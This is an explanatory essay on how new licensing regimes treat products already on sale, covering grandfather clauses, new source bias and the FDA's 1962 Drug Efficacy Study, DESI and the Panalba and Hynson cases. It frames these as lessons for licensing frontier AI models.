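# Grandfathering and retroactive review: how new licensing regimes treat products already in use, from 1962 drugs to frontier AI models

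## What a license changes, and why existing products are a problem

A license is permission that a firm must obtain from a public authority, for itself or for a product, before it may lawfully sell or operate the product. The authority can later suspend or revoke the license. Governments license medicines, aircraft, pesticides and nuclear plants. They often start licensing a type of product when some are already on sale, and then have to decide what happens to those existing products. A grandfather clause exempts them from the new requirement, either entirely or until a stated event. A retroactive review assesses them against a standard that is newer than they are.

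Congress faced this choice in 1962, when it began to require proof that drugs work. Legislators face it again with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which companies have mostly released without prior approval. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "grandfathering" to the Jim Crow era, when US states set high barriers to voting but waived them for anyone whose grandparent had been eligible to vote, so that white citizens could vote while Black citizens were kept out.

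### What a license does

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary grant of permission to do what a statute otherwise prohibits. The grant needs a basis in statute, and courts can review it. Once sale without a license is unlawful, the agency can stop an unlicensed seller by showing that the seller has no license, without having to show that the product hurt anyone. The US Administrative Procedure Act defines "license" more broadly, to include even a statutory exemption. The narrower sense is more useful here because an exemption leaves an agency nothing to withdraw.

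A license also shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the firm. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Peter Huber, 1983) contrasts "screening", or licensing in advance, with "standard setting", under which firms operate freely until an agency writes a rule against a hazard. When the US workplace safety agency tried to limit exposure to benzene, a carcinogen, the Supreme Court held in 1980 that the agency had to demonstrate a "significant risk", rather than employers having to demonstrate safety. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can reject a new food additive simply because it does not know whether the additive is safe. Delay by the agency costs a license applicant money but saves money for a firm awaiting a standard.

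The authority still controls the license after approval. If unfavorable evidence turns up later, the authority can suspend the license, which makes sale unlawful again. Statutes differ on what must happen before a suspension, such as a hearing or some showing of danger.

### Why an existing product can escape

Suppose that a country has never licensed gas heaters. A firm called Alder has sold one model for six years when a new act bans the sale of gas heaters without a license from the Heater Office, but exempts models already on sale. In February a second firm, Birch, applies to sell a new heater. The Office finds the tests inadequate and refuses, so Birch cannot sell it. In March doctors report that Alder's heater leaks carbon monoxide and has poisoned customers. The Office can suspend any license it has issued, but Alder has no license and does not need one, so it can keep selling the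 heater.

Most governments could act against Alder without a licensing regime, because many authorities have a general power to seize or recall harmful goods. But the authority usually has to prove the harm, and sales may continue while it gathers the proof. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes the best-known American example. In 1937 the drug maker S.E. Massengill shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but the medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect what was left, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before sale.

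The elixir killed quickly and the cause was easy to find. An agency without licensing power has more trouble with harms that are slower or less certain. In *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, Wansley (2016) argues that US agencies need a lot of information before they can regulate a new technology, so they wait. By the time an agency can justify a rule, the industry has consolidated and gained political strength, which makes it a much stronger opponent.

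### Five ways to treat existing products

A legislature that creates a license has five main options for the products already on sale.

| Design | Who bears the burden of proof | Can the authority suspend the product on the first day? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt existing products | The authority, which must prove harm under some other law | No, because there is no license |
| Give each one a deemed license, which arises automatically by law | The authority at first, since the seller proves nothing to get the license; the law can shift the burden by letting the authority demand evidence | Yes |
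| Let them stay until the authority calls for an application | Nobody has to prove anything under the licensing law until the call; then the seller | No, unless the law adds a separate power |
| Let them stay if the seller applies by a deadline | The seller, once it has to apply | No, unless the law adds a separate power |
| Ban them until approved | The seller, from the first day | It has no need to, because sale is already unlawful |

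New rules often exempt existing products outright. US emission rules for cars and lawnmowers, for example, generally apply only to new machines and let owners run old ones for as long as they work (Huber 2011, *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*). Other exemptions last until a triggering event, such as the modification of a power plant. An owner who controls that event has a strong reason to avoid it.

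A deemed license differs greatly in law from an exemption, although under both the product stays on sale and the seller files nothing. Biber and Ruhl describe a similar instrument, the "general permit", which allows a whole class of activity until the agency withdraws its approval. Under a general permit the agency can demand information, attach conditions or withdraw the approval, whereas it cannot single out one project that meets the terms of an exemption and bring it back under regulation.

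An authority that calls for applications can review the most worrying products first, but the pace then depends on its workload. Under the US hazardous-waste statute, existing facilities kept "interim status" until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled on their permit applications. Bruce Huber reports that thousands of applications piled up and that interim status lasted for years.

A deadline gives the seller something to lose by waiting. Owners of existing underground storage tanks in the United States had until December 22, 1998 to upgrade or close them, and faced fines of up to $11,000 a day if they kept using a substandard tank. Even so, federal auditors estimated that over a quarter of tanks broke the rules. An application deadline has another weakness, because a seller can apply on time and then wait for a decision that the authority cannot make soon. The law has to settle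 whether the product stays on sale in the meantime.

The ban is the strictest design on paper. Bruce Huber asks readers to imagine that every car on the road had to meet the newest emission standards by next January 1. Few legislatures would impose such a rule without a transition period, during which existing products may stay in use before they must comply. An agency can also soften a ban on its own through enforcement discretion, its choice not to act against unlawful products. Users then keep the product, and the seller keeps selling it with no legal right to do so.

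### The case for sparing existing products

The first argument politicians make for sparing existing products is reliance. Hsu (2006) writes that Congress spared existing power plants in 1977 on the reasoning that a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that governments do not change the rules in the middle of the game. Legal scholars have been fairly critical of this argument. Bruce Huber points out that, taken to its logical end, it would forbid any change in the law. It also rewards firms that build to the letter of today's rules over firms that prepare for tomorrow's. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like the other uncertainties investors face, which markets normally deal with. That answer seems stronger against investors' claims than against users',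 because a patient who depends on a drug did not price in the risk that it would disappear.

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, offers a better argument, based on cost. Suppose a factory installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, in line with the rules at the time, and a cheaper and more effective scrubber has since appeared. A new factory should install the new scrubber. If the old factory did the same, it would bear the full cost of buying and fitting it, but society would gain only the difference in harm between the two scrubbers. Let H₀ be the expected harm with no scrubber, H₁ the harm with the old one and H₂ the harm with the new one, and let c be the cost of installing the new one. Installation at a new factory is worthwhile if c < H₀ − H₂. Replacement at the old factory is worthwhile only if c < H₁ − H₂, which is a harder test because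 H₁ is smaller than H₀. If, for illustration, the three harms are 10, 3 and 2 and the cost is 4, the new factory prevents 8 units of harm at a cost of 4, while the old factory prevents only 1 unit at the same cost.

The reasoning covers durable precautions such as equipment, but not continuing effort, such as how often a firm inspects a tank for leaks. Shavell would adjust the required effort for everyone as knowledge changes. The reasoning also fits licensing less well than pollution control. Rebuilding an old factory is costly, whereas a license applicant first has to supply evidence, and testing an old product need not cost more than testing a new one. Bruce Huber writes that US laws requiring firms to collect or disclose information typically apply to old and new alike.

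An old product also has a record from years of use, which can reveal faults that no test before sale would find and show what the product is good for. Inferring that a product is safe because it has no known problems is reasonable for harms that appear quickly and have an obvious cause, but weak for slow or common harms, especially if nobody had a duty to collect the data. Peter Huber, a critic of licensing, doubts that legislatures are lenient toward old hazards because they understand them, noting that information is poor even on asbestos and wood fires.

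An agency may also lack the capacity to review every existing product, as Bruce Huber shows in his detailed account of US pesticide law. At least 30,000 pesticide products were on the market when Congress adopted a new environmental standard in 1972 and ordered EPA to re-register all of them between October 1974 and October 1976. The pesticide office asked for 100 more technicians and got 15 to 20. It reviewed products in batches that shared an active ingredient, and accepted test results on file without checking them against current science. Even so, most of the old products had no full assessment fifteen years after the act. EPA finished only after 2000, decades past the deadline, and after Congress had raised industry fees in 1988 to pay for the work.

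EPA could cancel or suspend an old pesticide during those years, but Congress required it to compensate holders of unsold stock out of its own operating budget. A ban on one popular product could have left the agency without enough money for the rest of its work. By 1980 it had processed only one round of claims. Limited capacity is a good reason to review existing products in stages, but the pesticide program suggests that old products are in effect exempt if the agency lacks the staff to carry out the reviews or the money to suspend a product.

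### New source bias

The main economic objection to grandfathering is that it changes how long old products last. A rule that adds to the cost of new units alone makes old ones worth keeping, an effect known as new source bias. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, derives it from ordinary investment theory. A firm buys a new machine if

∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M,

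where NR is the net revenue the machine earns, C(t) its maintenance cost, which rises with age, r the interest rate, T the machine's working life and M its price. In a competitive market the firm runs the machine until maintenance eats up the revenue, that is, until C(T) = NR. Regulation of new machines raises M. Firms then stop buying until NR has risen to match, and a higher NR makes it profitable to run old machines for longer. If the old machines are also the dirtier ones, a stricter rule for new machines can increase total pollution for a time.

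Coal-fired boilers are the best-studied case. In 1977 Congress required an expensive permit process, called New Source Review, for new boilers and for old ones that owners substantially modified. Lawmakers expected the exempt boilers to retire after about 30 years. Bialek and colleagues found that more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. Boilers can outlast forecasts for other reasons, so the published successor to their paper, which also accounts for state pollution rules, is better evidence. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. It puts the damage from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. Even Shavell, who defends grandfathering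 in principle, finds this exemption problematic because it lasts so long and lets owners modify old plants significantly without losing it.

The effect is not always so large. For the 1981 US car standards, Stavins cites an estimate that new-car sales fell by 2 to 5 percent over five years, and that carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the rule, but 4.5 percent lower by 1990. Cars wear out faster than power plants, and he expects the bias to do most harm where products last long and newer versions are much cleaner. The evidence on coal plants is also mixed. One study he cites found that regulation raised the age of plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, by Bushnell and Wolfram, found some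 evidence that owners of exempt older plants cut capital spending because of the risk that regulators would enforce New Source Review against them.

Incumbent firms know they benefit from this. Stavins explains that strict standards can raise prices and profits across an industry, but that the profits last only if something keeps new competitors out, such as a rule that costs newcomers more. Licensing has some of this effect even without a grandfather clause, because a firm that has been through the process once finds the next application easier.

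Stricter review of new products may hurt safer replacements most. Peter Huber cites the artificial sweetener saccharin, which Congress kept legal by special act although scientists thought it carried some risk. Its rival aspartame took ten years to win approval, and the FDA could not lawfully approve it merely for being safer than saccharin. Huber would judge a new product against the one it would replace, but regulators could equally review the old product sooner. His argument depends heavily on the premise that new products are almost always safer than old ones. A rule that slows replacement does less damage where a new version may be more dangerous than the last, as with AI models that grow more capable at each release.

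Few of these authors conclude that a legislature should never exempt an existing product. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, object to exemptions without significant limits, which they say create bad incentives and cannot be justified as fair. The coal exemption had a formal limit, since modifying a plant ended it, but the owners decided when to modify.

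## How the United States reviewed drugs sold before 1962

Under the 1938 drug act, a company's application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. The company had to submit evidence that the drug was safe, but generally did not have to prove that it worked. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the agency sometimes asked for such proof when a company claimed its drug treated a deadly condition that already had an effective treatment. The agency reasoned that giving patients with such a condition a worthless drug was unsafe.

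Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on drug prices in 1959. According to Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform*, his bill had little chance until the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The FDA had never approved thalidomide, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, found the evidence of its safety inadequate. Congress dropped Kefauver's price controls but kept the requirement that companies prove new drugs worked, which went well beyond the safety concerns thalidomide had raised.

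### What Congress did with the old drugs

The *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which became law on October 10, made "substantial evidence" of effectiveness a condition of approval. They defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. An application could also no longer take effect just because the FDA had not objected. The agency now had 180 days either to approve it or to offer the company a hearing.

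Thousands of drugs were on sale that the FDA had cleared only for safety. Under section 107(c) of the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, any application in effect on the day before enactment counted as approved under the new law. For two years, the government could not withdraw that approval for lack of effectiveness. The protection covered only the uses already on the label, so a company that wanted to add a use had to prove that the drug worked for it. A separate clause exempted some drugs that were on sale without an application in effect.

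The government could still act on safety during the two-year delay. If the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department included the FDA, found that an old drug posed an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary could suspend its approval immediately. The Secretary could not delegate the decision to suspend, and the company would get an expedited hearing afterwards. If evidence showed that a drug was unsafe, the Secretary could also withdraw its approval after giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing.

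From October 10, 1964, the government could use the same withdrawal procedure against drugs that lacked proof of effectiveness. It had to open the case, point to some new information, and show that substantial evidence of the drug's effect was missing. It did not have to show that the drug was useless, so a company without good trials would lose.

Congress set no deadline for the FDA to start or finish reviewing the old drugs. The agency signed a contract for the review in June 1966, twenty months after it could first have acted on the results.

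### The Drug Efficacy Study

The FDA had too few staff to judge so many drugs itself. In April 1966 its new commissioner, James Goddard, turned to the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. The Academy's National Research Council ran the Drug Efficacy Study.

The FDA first sought evidence from the companies. In the agency's *New Drugs* (1966), an order dated July 9, Goddard told everyone who held an application approved between 1938 and October 10, 1962 to report within 60 days. Each company had to send the drug's formula, its current labels and package inserts, a list of roughly five to ten key publications, and any unpublished data that bore on its claims. A company could comply and still argue that the law did not require it to. Goddard relied on a clause of the 1962 act that let the FDA demand records and data from anyone with an approved application.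 The deemed license helped because it made the companies license holders with a duty to report. A company that repeatedly or deliberately failed to file required reports could lose its approval for that reason alone.

According to the National Academy of Sciences' report *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*, a policy committee with members from academic and professional medicine, pharmacology, medical sociology and the drug industry drew up guidelines. The Academy then assembled 180 specialists into 30 panels of six, each responsible for a category of drugs. Five panels reviewed anti-infective drugs, two reviewed heart and circulation drugs, and one reviewed allergy drugs. The panel chairmen first met on September 9, 1966, two days after the companies' reports were due.

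A panel drew on the company's submission, further evidence it requested from the company, the FDA's files, and medical literature the panelists found themselves. It then rated each claim on the label separately. A claim, or indication, is a use for which the label recommends the drug, so a single drug might need half a dozen ratings.

The panels covered about 3,400 formulations and 16,000 claims in three years. Each six-member panel reviewed an average of about 113 formulations and 530 claims, or some 15 claims a month. The load was more manageable than these averages suggest because many products closely resembled one another. For example, the two cardiovascular panels had about 300 products between them, and more than 50 of these were crude preparations of a single plant, *Rauwolfia serpentina*, used to treat high blood pressure.

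The Academy finished its review in June 1969, while EPA's review of old pesticides took decades. EPA had far more products to review, but the FDA also avoided a staff shortage like EPA's by using outside experts. The FDA had to do the legal work that followed with its own staff.

### The six ratings

The panels used six ratings. The ratings were advice to the FDA and did not bind a company until the agency acted on them. The table lists the usual consequences of each.

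| Rating | Meaning | What the company had to do once the FDA adopted the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Good evidence supports the claim | Obtain approval of a supplement to its old application, and bring the label into line |
| Probably effective | The drug probably works, but the evidence falls short | Disclose the rating on the label and submit better evidence, usually within 12 months |
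| Possibly effective | There is little evidence, though more might emerge | Disclose the rating and submit better evidence, usually within six months |
| Ineffective | No acceptable evidence supports the claim | Delete the claim or contest the finding; if no effective claim remained, the drug faced withdrawal |
| Ineffective as a fixed combination | There is no good reason to think that each ingredient adds to the effect of the mixture | Show that each ingredient contributes, change the formula, or face withdrawal |
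| Effective, but | The drug works for the claim, with a reservation, such as the existence of a safer alternative | Nothing definite until the Academy clarified the rating |

The "effective, but" rating caused trouble because a drug could meet the 1962 act's standard for effectiveness even if doctors should prefer another drug. The Academy held a conference on the problem in April 1971 and re-evaluated the drugs with that rating in 18 specialties that year.

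Doctors were still prescribing drugs for uses that experts had questioned by giving them one of the two middle ratings. The FDA's rule on *Disclosure of drug efficacy study evaluations in labeling and advertising* treats a drug as misbranded if the label repeats a doubtful claim without giving the rating. The company had to print the rating in a prominent box, in type at least as large as the surrounding text, and mark the claim in advertisements with an asterisk or something similar. It had 90 days from the FDA's notice to submit the new label. The FDA acknowledged in the rule that the panels' conclusions had been slow to reach prescribers.

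Such a disclosure is much milder than a suspension, and an agency can require it long before it has enough evidence to withdraw a product. How many doctors changed their prescriptions because of the boxes is a separate question.

### From a rating to a decision

The FDA called the next stage Drug Efficacy Study Implementation, or DESI. The agency re-evaluated each panel report and published its own initial finding in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Companies could then send in more data, which the FDA considered before classifying each claim as effective or lacking substantial evidence of effectiveness, with no category in between.

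The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains what happens after a drug's effectiveness is reviewed. If the drug is effective for at least one claim, the company can sell it for that claim, provided the FDA has approved an application covering both safety and effectiveness. If the evidence is lacking, the FDA offers the company a chance to request a hearing, but it may deny the request. If it does, or if nobody requests a hearing, the FDA publishes an order withdrawing the approval, and selling the drug becomes unlawful.

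The finding on a drug also covered its copies. Many firms had been selling drugs identical or similar to approved ones without ever applying to the FDA, and if the original failed, these had to leave the market too. Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, quotes the agency's estimate that there were five such products for every one with a safety approval. By that estimate, the study's findings on 3,400 formulations also applied to about 17,000 others.

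If the original drug passed, the makers of copies needed their own approvals. Making each of them repeat clinical trials on a drug the FDA had just found effective would have been wasteful, so in 1970 the agency introduced the abbreviated new drug application. The maker of an identical product could rely on the DESI finding and had to show mainly that it made and labeled the drug properly. Makers of drugs that were only related or similar would usually have needed a full application.

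The abbreviated route at first covered only copies of drugs that predated the 1962 act. In July 1983, a House subcommittee took up a bill to extend it to later drugs (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Drug Legislation*, 1983), and Congress passed such a law the next year. Most American generic drugs now reach the market this way. The review of old products made it cheaper for competitors to enter, whereas licensing tends to protect firms that already have approval.

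### What the review found

The published counts look inconsistent mostly because they cover different groups of drugs. According to the FDA's history, about 4,000 drugs from 1938 to 1962 were still on the market, and 85 percent of them were prescription drugs. That works out to 3,400, the number usually given for the study, and the FDA told Congress in 2016 that those 3,400 were prescription drugs. The other 600 or so were therefore probably sold without a prescription.

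The final tally for 1984 covers 3,443 products:

- The FDA found 2,225 of them effective, or about 65 percent.
- It found 1,051 not effective, or about 31 percent.
- The remaining 167 were still pending, or about 5 percent.

According to the FDA's history, the program was 98 percent complete by 1984, slightly more than these figures imply. The history also says that about a third of the drugs were ineffective, which closely matches the figures.

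The panels rated only 12 percent of the drugs effective for *all* their claims, a figure that is also cited as the share of drugs that were effective. The 2,225 are drugs that the FDA found effective for *one or more* claims. For example, a drug that a panel rated effective for four claims and possibly effective for a fifth would not be in the 12 percent. If the company deleted the fifth claim, the FDA could approve the drug for the other four, and it would be counted in the 2,225.

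Labels made 4.7 claims on average, so few drugs were likely to pass on every claim. The panels rated 40 percent of claims below "effective". If each claim had an independent 60 percent chance of passing, a drug with 4.7 claims would pass on all of them about 9 percent of the time (0.6^4.7 ≈ 0.09), which is not far from the panels' 12 percent. The 12 percent figure is also older than the 1984 figure. By 1984 companies had dropped claims, sent in more data and in some cases run new trials.

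The 12 percent figure therefore reflects how loosely companies wrote their labels more than how many drugs were worthless. For a regulator deciding what to remove, the 1,051 products with no supported claim matter more. They were still a large share of medicines that had already passed one government review and that doctors had prescribed for years.

The panels also found faults in package inserts. Freis (1970) complains in *Cardiovascular Drugs*, an editorial written for the two cardiovascular panels, that companies had not revised some inserts for years. Some inserts for digitalis, a heart drug, failed to warn that patients who lose potassium while taking common diuretics are more easily poisoned by it. Other inserts gave only the lowest effective dose, which limited side effects but would not have lowered many patients' blood pressure. The FDA learned of these safety problems because it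 had asked about effectiveness.

### What stayed on sale, and for how long

Nearly all the drugs stayed on the market during the review. FDA policy allows a drug to remain on sale while its DESI case is open. Most products stayed on sale this way for some years after the panels reported in 1969, and a few did for half a century.

Isoxsuprine, sold as Vasodilan, is one of the slowest cases. It is a peripheral vasodilator, a class of drugs that companies promoted for poor circulation in the limbs. Freis reports that the claims for this class often rested on a few testimonials, with nothing resembling a controlled trial. The FDA classified isoxsuprine's uses as "possibly effective", and the label carried the box. That rating was supposed to give the company about six months to find better evidence. The FDA's formal docket number for the drug dates from 1984. The case was on the agency's list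 of pending proceedings in August 2006 and again in March 2016, when an appeal was waiting in the commissioner's office. The FDA published its final decision on July 15, 2020, 51 years after the panels finished and nearly 58 years after the act.

Pentaerythritol tetranitrate, a similar drug for angina (chest pain caused by heart disease), received its final decision two days earlier. It is a long-acting nitrate, as is extended-release oral nitroglycerin, the subject of one of the six proceedings that the FDA still lists as open. Two others concern Donnatal, a mixture of a sedative and plant extracts for irritable bowel syndrome. Donnatal is still labeled "possibly" effective, under a docket that the FDA opened in 1975.

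A single open case can cover many products, because copies of a drug stay on sale along with the original. When the FDA checked its drug directory in February 2016, the open cases covered about 20 active ingredients and slightly fewer than 250 listed products. Only about 50 of those were associated with approved products. The other 200 or so had no approval and stayed on the market through the agency's enforcement discretion.

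A seller profits from delay because it can keep selling a drug until the case closes. The 1962 act gave companies the right to contest a withdrawal and set no deadline for the FDA to finish. The emergency power was of little help because a drug that is merely ineffective is rarely an imminent hazard. The FDA's history describes the process as challenging and often litigious. Even so, the agency had dealt with at least 95 percent of the products by 1984, and only a small remainder of cases lasted until 2020.

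### Criticism of the panels

Panel members admitted that their evidence was thin. Freis writes that several categories of drugs had no well-designed controlled trials. The cardiovascular panels could not find one conclusive trial showing that long-acting nitrates, taken regularly by mouth, prevent angina. The six specialists on each panel had to rely on published reports and their own clinical experience. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which defines substantial evidence as controlled investigations and does not mention specialists' opinions.

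There are two replies to this. First, a panel's rating only began the legal process. The FDA then reviewed the evidence again, and the company could submit a proper trial. Second, the question under the act is whether good evidence exists, which a panel can answer by searching for trials and finding none. Reliance on clinical experience seems a more serious problem where it helped a drug. A panelist who had prescribed a nitrate for years might well have called it "possibly effective" when the published evidence supported no rating above "ineffective".

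Freis describes a 1957 study of angina drugs in which half of the patients who took a placebo reported fewer attacks over the first two to four months. None of the long-acting oral drugs in the study did better than the placebo. Doctors who gave any of these drugs would have seen many patients improve, and would naturally have credited the drug. Years on the market can reveal that a product is dangerous, but they provide very little evidence of whether it works if the condition it treats comes and goes.

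Better trials were possible but hard to run. Only about a quarter of the patients referred to the 1957 study were suitable for it. Some of the rest had chest pain from other causes, had too few attacks to measure, or would not keep records. Freis proposed observing patients for several months, then running trials at several clinics at once in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking the drug. He thought this was reasonable because companies had already produced good evidence for digitalis, diuretics and many blood pressure drugs. The 1962 act left sellers to pay for such trials, and no single seller had much reason to do so for a drug that was old, cheap and widely copied.

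The treatment of combination drugs was more contentious. Mintz (1969), in *FDA and Panalba*, reports that five panels reviewed products that combined an antibiotic with another antibiotic or a sulfa drug in fixed proportions. The panels objected that a fixed ratio prevents doctors from adjusting the dose of each ingredient, though a company could fairly say that its mixture contained only effective ingredients and that doctors and patients liked the convenience. Upjohn, which made the best-known of these mixtures, fought the FDA in court. The final report, the National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), includes a separate white paper on antimicrobial combinations.

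The panels accepted some mixtures. Freis approves of a tablet that combines a diuretic with reserpine, a blood pressure drug, if the doses match those the patient is already known to need. He objects to products that pair a working drug with a useless one, or that contain too little of an ingredient to have any effect. Some companies had combined *Rauwolfia* with vitamins, which he attributes to "wishful thinking, blind faith, and ignorance". The panels seem right, at least, that each ingredient should contribute something, because a mixture carries the risks of all of them.

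Critics could also question the panels' independence. Tobbell shows that drug companies had spent two decades building ties with academic physicians through consultancies, fellowships and grants. In the 1960s the two groups set up an expert body, the Drug Research Board, to advise the government on drug policy. Tobbell interprets this as a way for the industry to limit the FDA's new authority. The study recruited from the same profession, and the industry had members on the committee that wrote its guidelines. William Middleton, who chaired the study, corresponded with or about the Drug Research Board from 1963 to 1965, according to the Academy's archive. These ties did not soften the ratings much, if at all, since the panels passed only about one drug in eight on all its claims.

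*Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, a critique of how the FDA handles approved drugs that later disappoint, treats the study as a model. It argues that agencies are reluctant to reopen their own approvals, and that giving outsiders a say in when to act is one remedy. The study supports part of this argument. Thirty panels of outsiders judged 16,000 claims in three years and were willing to fault drugs the FDA had cleared. But only the government could withdraw an approval, and the long delays came after the panels had finished.

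## Removing the drugs that failed, and the drugs the review missed

By 1969 the FDA knew which old drugs it wanted to remove, but the 1962 act gave each company the opportunity for a hearing first. A full hearing, with witnesses and cross-examination, could last for weeks, and the agency could not hold thousands of them. So it planned to refuse a hearing to any company that had no well-controlled study to present. The drug industry treated Upjohn's fight over Panalba as the test case.

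### Panalba

Panalba combined tetracycline, which works against a wide range of infections, with a second antibiotic, novobiocin. The panels concluded that the combination worked no better than either drug alone. Mintz reports that Herbert Ley, the FDA commissioner, testified that about one in five patients could expect an allergic or similar reaction to novobiocin. Most of these reactions were rashes, but some patients suffered severe, temporary liver damage. Upjohn had told the FDA of 12 deaths among users, 11 of them from blood disorders.

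Upjohn also had evidence against Panalba. The FDA learned of it only because an inspector searched the company's files in Kalamazoo, Michigan, in March 1969 and found controlled studies that Upjohn had sponsored in 1960 and earlier. FDA rules had required companies to submit such material in 1964 and again in 1966. In one double-blind trial of 50 patients with pneumonia, Panalba did no better than tetracycline alone. In other studies, measurements of drug levels in the blood showed that Panalba delivered less of each antibiotic than a patient would get by taking that antibiotic alone. Upjohn replied that the studies supported no valid conclusions.

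*Upjohn Company v. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit decision that settled the case, recounts that in December 1968 the FDA proposed to stop certifying seven Upjohn products, including several forms of Panalba. The law then required the agency to certify antibiotics batch by batch, so ending certification would make further sales illegal. Upjohn had 30 days to produce evidence and got 120 more, an extension that Ley later called a mistake. Mintz says that Upjohn and Squibb, which made a similar combination, used the time to collect almost 3,500 letters of support from doctors, some of which copied wording the companies had suggested. The FDA received ten letters supporting its side.

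Upjohn also appealed to Robert Finch, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare. On May 5, 1969, its president and lawyers met him and asked for a hearing, with sales continuing in the meantime. Ley would have agreed to that if effectiveness had been the only issue, but he considered the drug hazardous. On the morning of May 9, a department lawyer told Ley that Finch wanted the hearing. An hour later, an investigator for a House subcommittee asked to see the FDA's files on antibiotic combinations, and by mid-afternoon Finch had reversed himself. Finch's defenders said that Upjohn had misled him into believing that the FDA had broken a promise.

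The FDA published its order on May 15, to take effect in 30 days. Upjohn sued, and a federal judge in Kalamazoo held that the company had no automatic right to a hearing, but barred the FDA from enforcing the order until 30 days after it had dealt with the company's objections. The agency rejected the objections in August and issued a final order in September, then agreed to wait for the appeals court. The Sixth Circuit ruled against Upjohn early in 1970, and on March 9 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to delay the ban any longer (*Upjohn Co. v. Finch*, 1970). Upjohn sold more than $30 million of the seven products a year, so the delay of almost ten months since the May order was worth roughly $25 million in sales. Time's *Clearing Out Old Medicines* reports that Panalba was then off the market and that the FDA wanted Squibb's combination to follow.

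Upjohn's main argument was that Panalba was widely used, which the seller of any popular existing product could also argue. Doctors had prescribed 750 million doses since 1957, and 23,000 doctors prescribed it regularly. The Sixth Circuit held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors are not substantial evidence that a drug works.

The company also argued that the FDA lacked the "new information" about its drugs that the statute required before a withdrawal. The court answered that the unanimous opinion of 30 experts was new information. It relied on an earlier decision that had let the FDA suspend a drug after a fresh assessment of clinical experience, some of it older than the approval. The ruling matters for any retroactive review because, if only new facts could reopen an approval, an authority would have to wait for something to go wrong before applying a higher standard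 to an old product.

The hardest question for the judges was whether Upjohn should have had a hearing. The company wanted to cross-examine the panelists, whose names the Academy kept secret until July 1969. The court held that the FDA could require Upjohn to show that it had suitable studies before granting a hearing. The FDA had found only three partly controlled studies in the 54 documents Upjohn filed, and cross-examining the panelists could not have improved that evidence. Upjohn's complaint about timing was more reasonable, because the FDA had published its detailed definition of a well-controlled study on the same day as its final order. A federal court in Delaware had ruled against the agency over the lack of notice. The Sixth Circuit declined to follow that ruling, because the FDA had been asking Upjohn for evidence since 1966.

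### When the FDA can refuse a hearing

Three years later, in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the procedure for the whole program. The case concerned Lutrexin, which Hynson sold for premature labor, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. When Hynson first applied, the FDA told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to justify its claims, but let the application take effect on safety grounds alone. For the efficacy review, Hynson sent a list of publications, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter, and later more data. The FDA refused Hynson a hearing and withdrew the drug's approval.

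The Court upheld in principle the FDA's power to deny a company a hearing. A company cannot win at a hearing without adequate and well-controlled studies, because the statute requires them. The FDA's rules require such a study to have a stated objective, a sound method for choosing patients, steps to reduce bias, a comparison with a control, and an account of how the researchers analyzed the results. The rules exclude isolated case reports and "random experience". If a company submits nothing that meets these requirements, a hearing could not change the outcome, and the Court held that neither the statute nor the Constitution requires one. The Court also reasoned that the FDA could not have done its job if every drug the panels had questioned had brought an automatic hearing.

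Hynson nevertheless won a hearing. A majority of the justices thought its submission was good enough to deserve one, though they disagreed about the submission's quality. Under the Court's test, judges must ask whether the defects the FDA has identified conclusively disqualify a study, so the FDA can refuse a hearing only when the failure is clear. Under *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, a later appeals decision, the FDA also cannot safely skip the hearing if its rules are too vague to show, from the documents alone, that the company must lose. An authority that wants to refuse hearings therefore has to write down beforehand what evidence it will accept.

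### Who decides whether a drug is "new"

The approval requirement applies only to a "new drug". Legally, even an old drug is new unless experts generally recognize it as safe and effective for the uses on its label. Even with that recognition, it remains new until people have used it widely or for long enough outside trials. Companies saw that this definition could keep their old drugs on the market, because a drug that was no longer new needed no approval, and the FDA had nothing to withdraw. They argued that doctors' testimony and the existing literature could prove general recognition, and some added that only a court could decide the question.

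The Court rejected both arguments in June 1973. It held in *Hynson* that experts' recognition counts only if it rests on the kind of studies that approval requires. Otherwise a drug could fail the effectiveness test and stay on sale because doctors believed in it.

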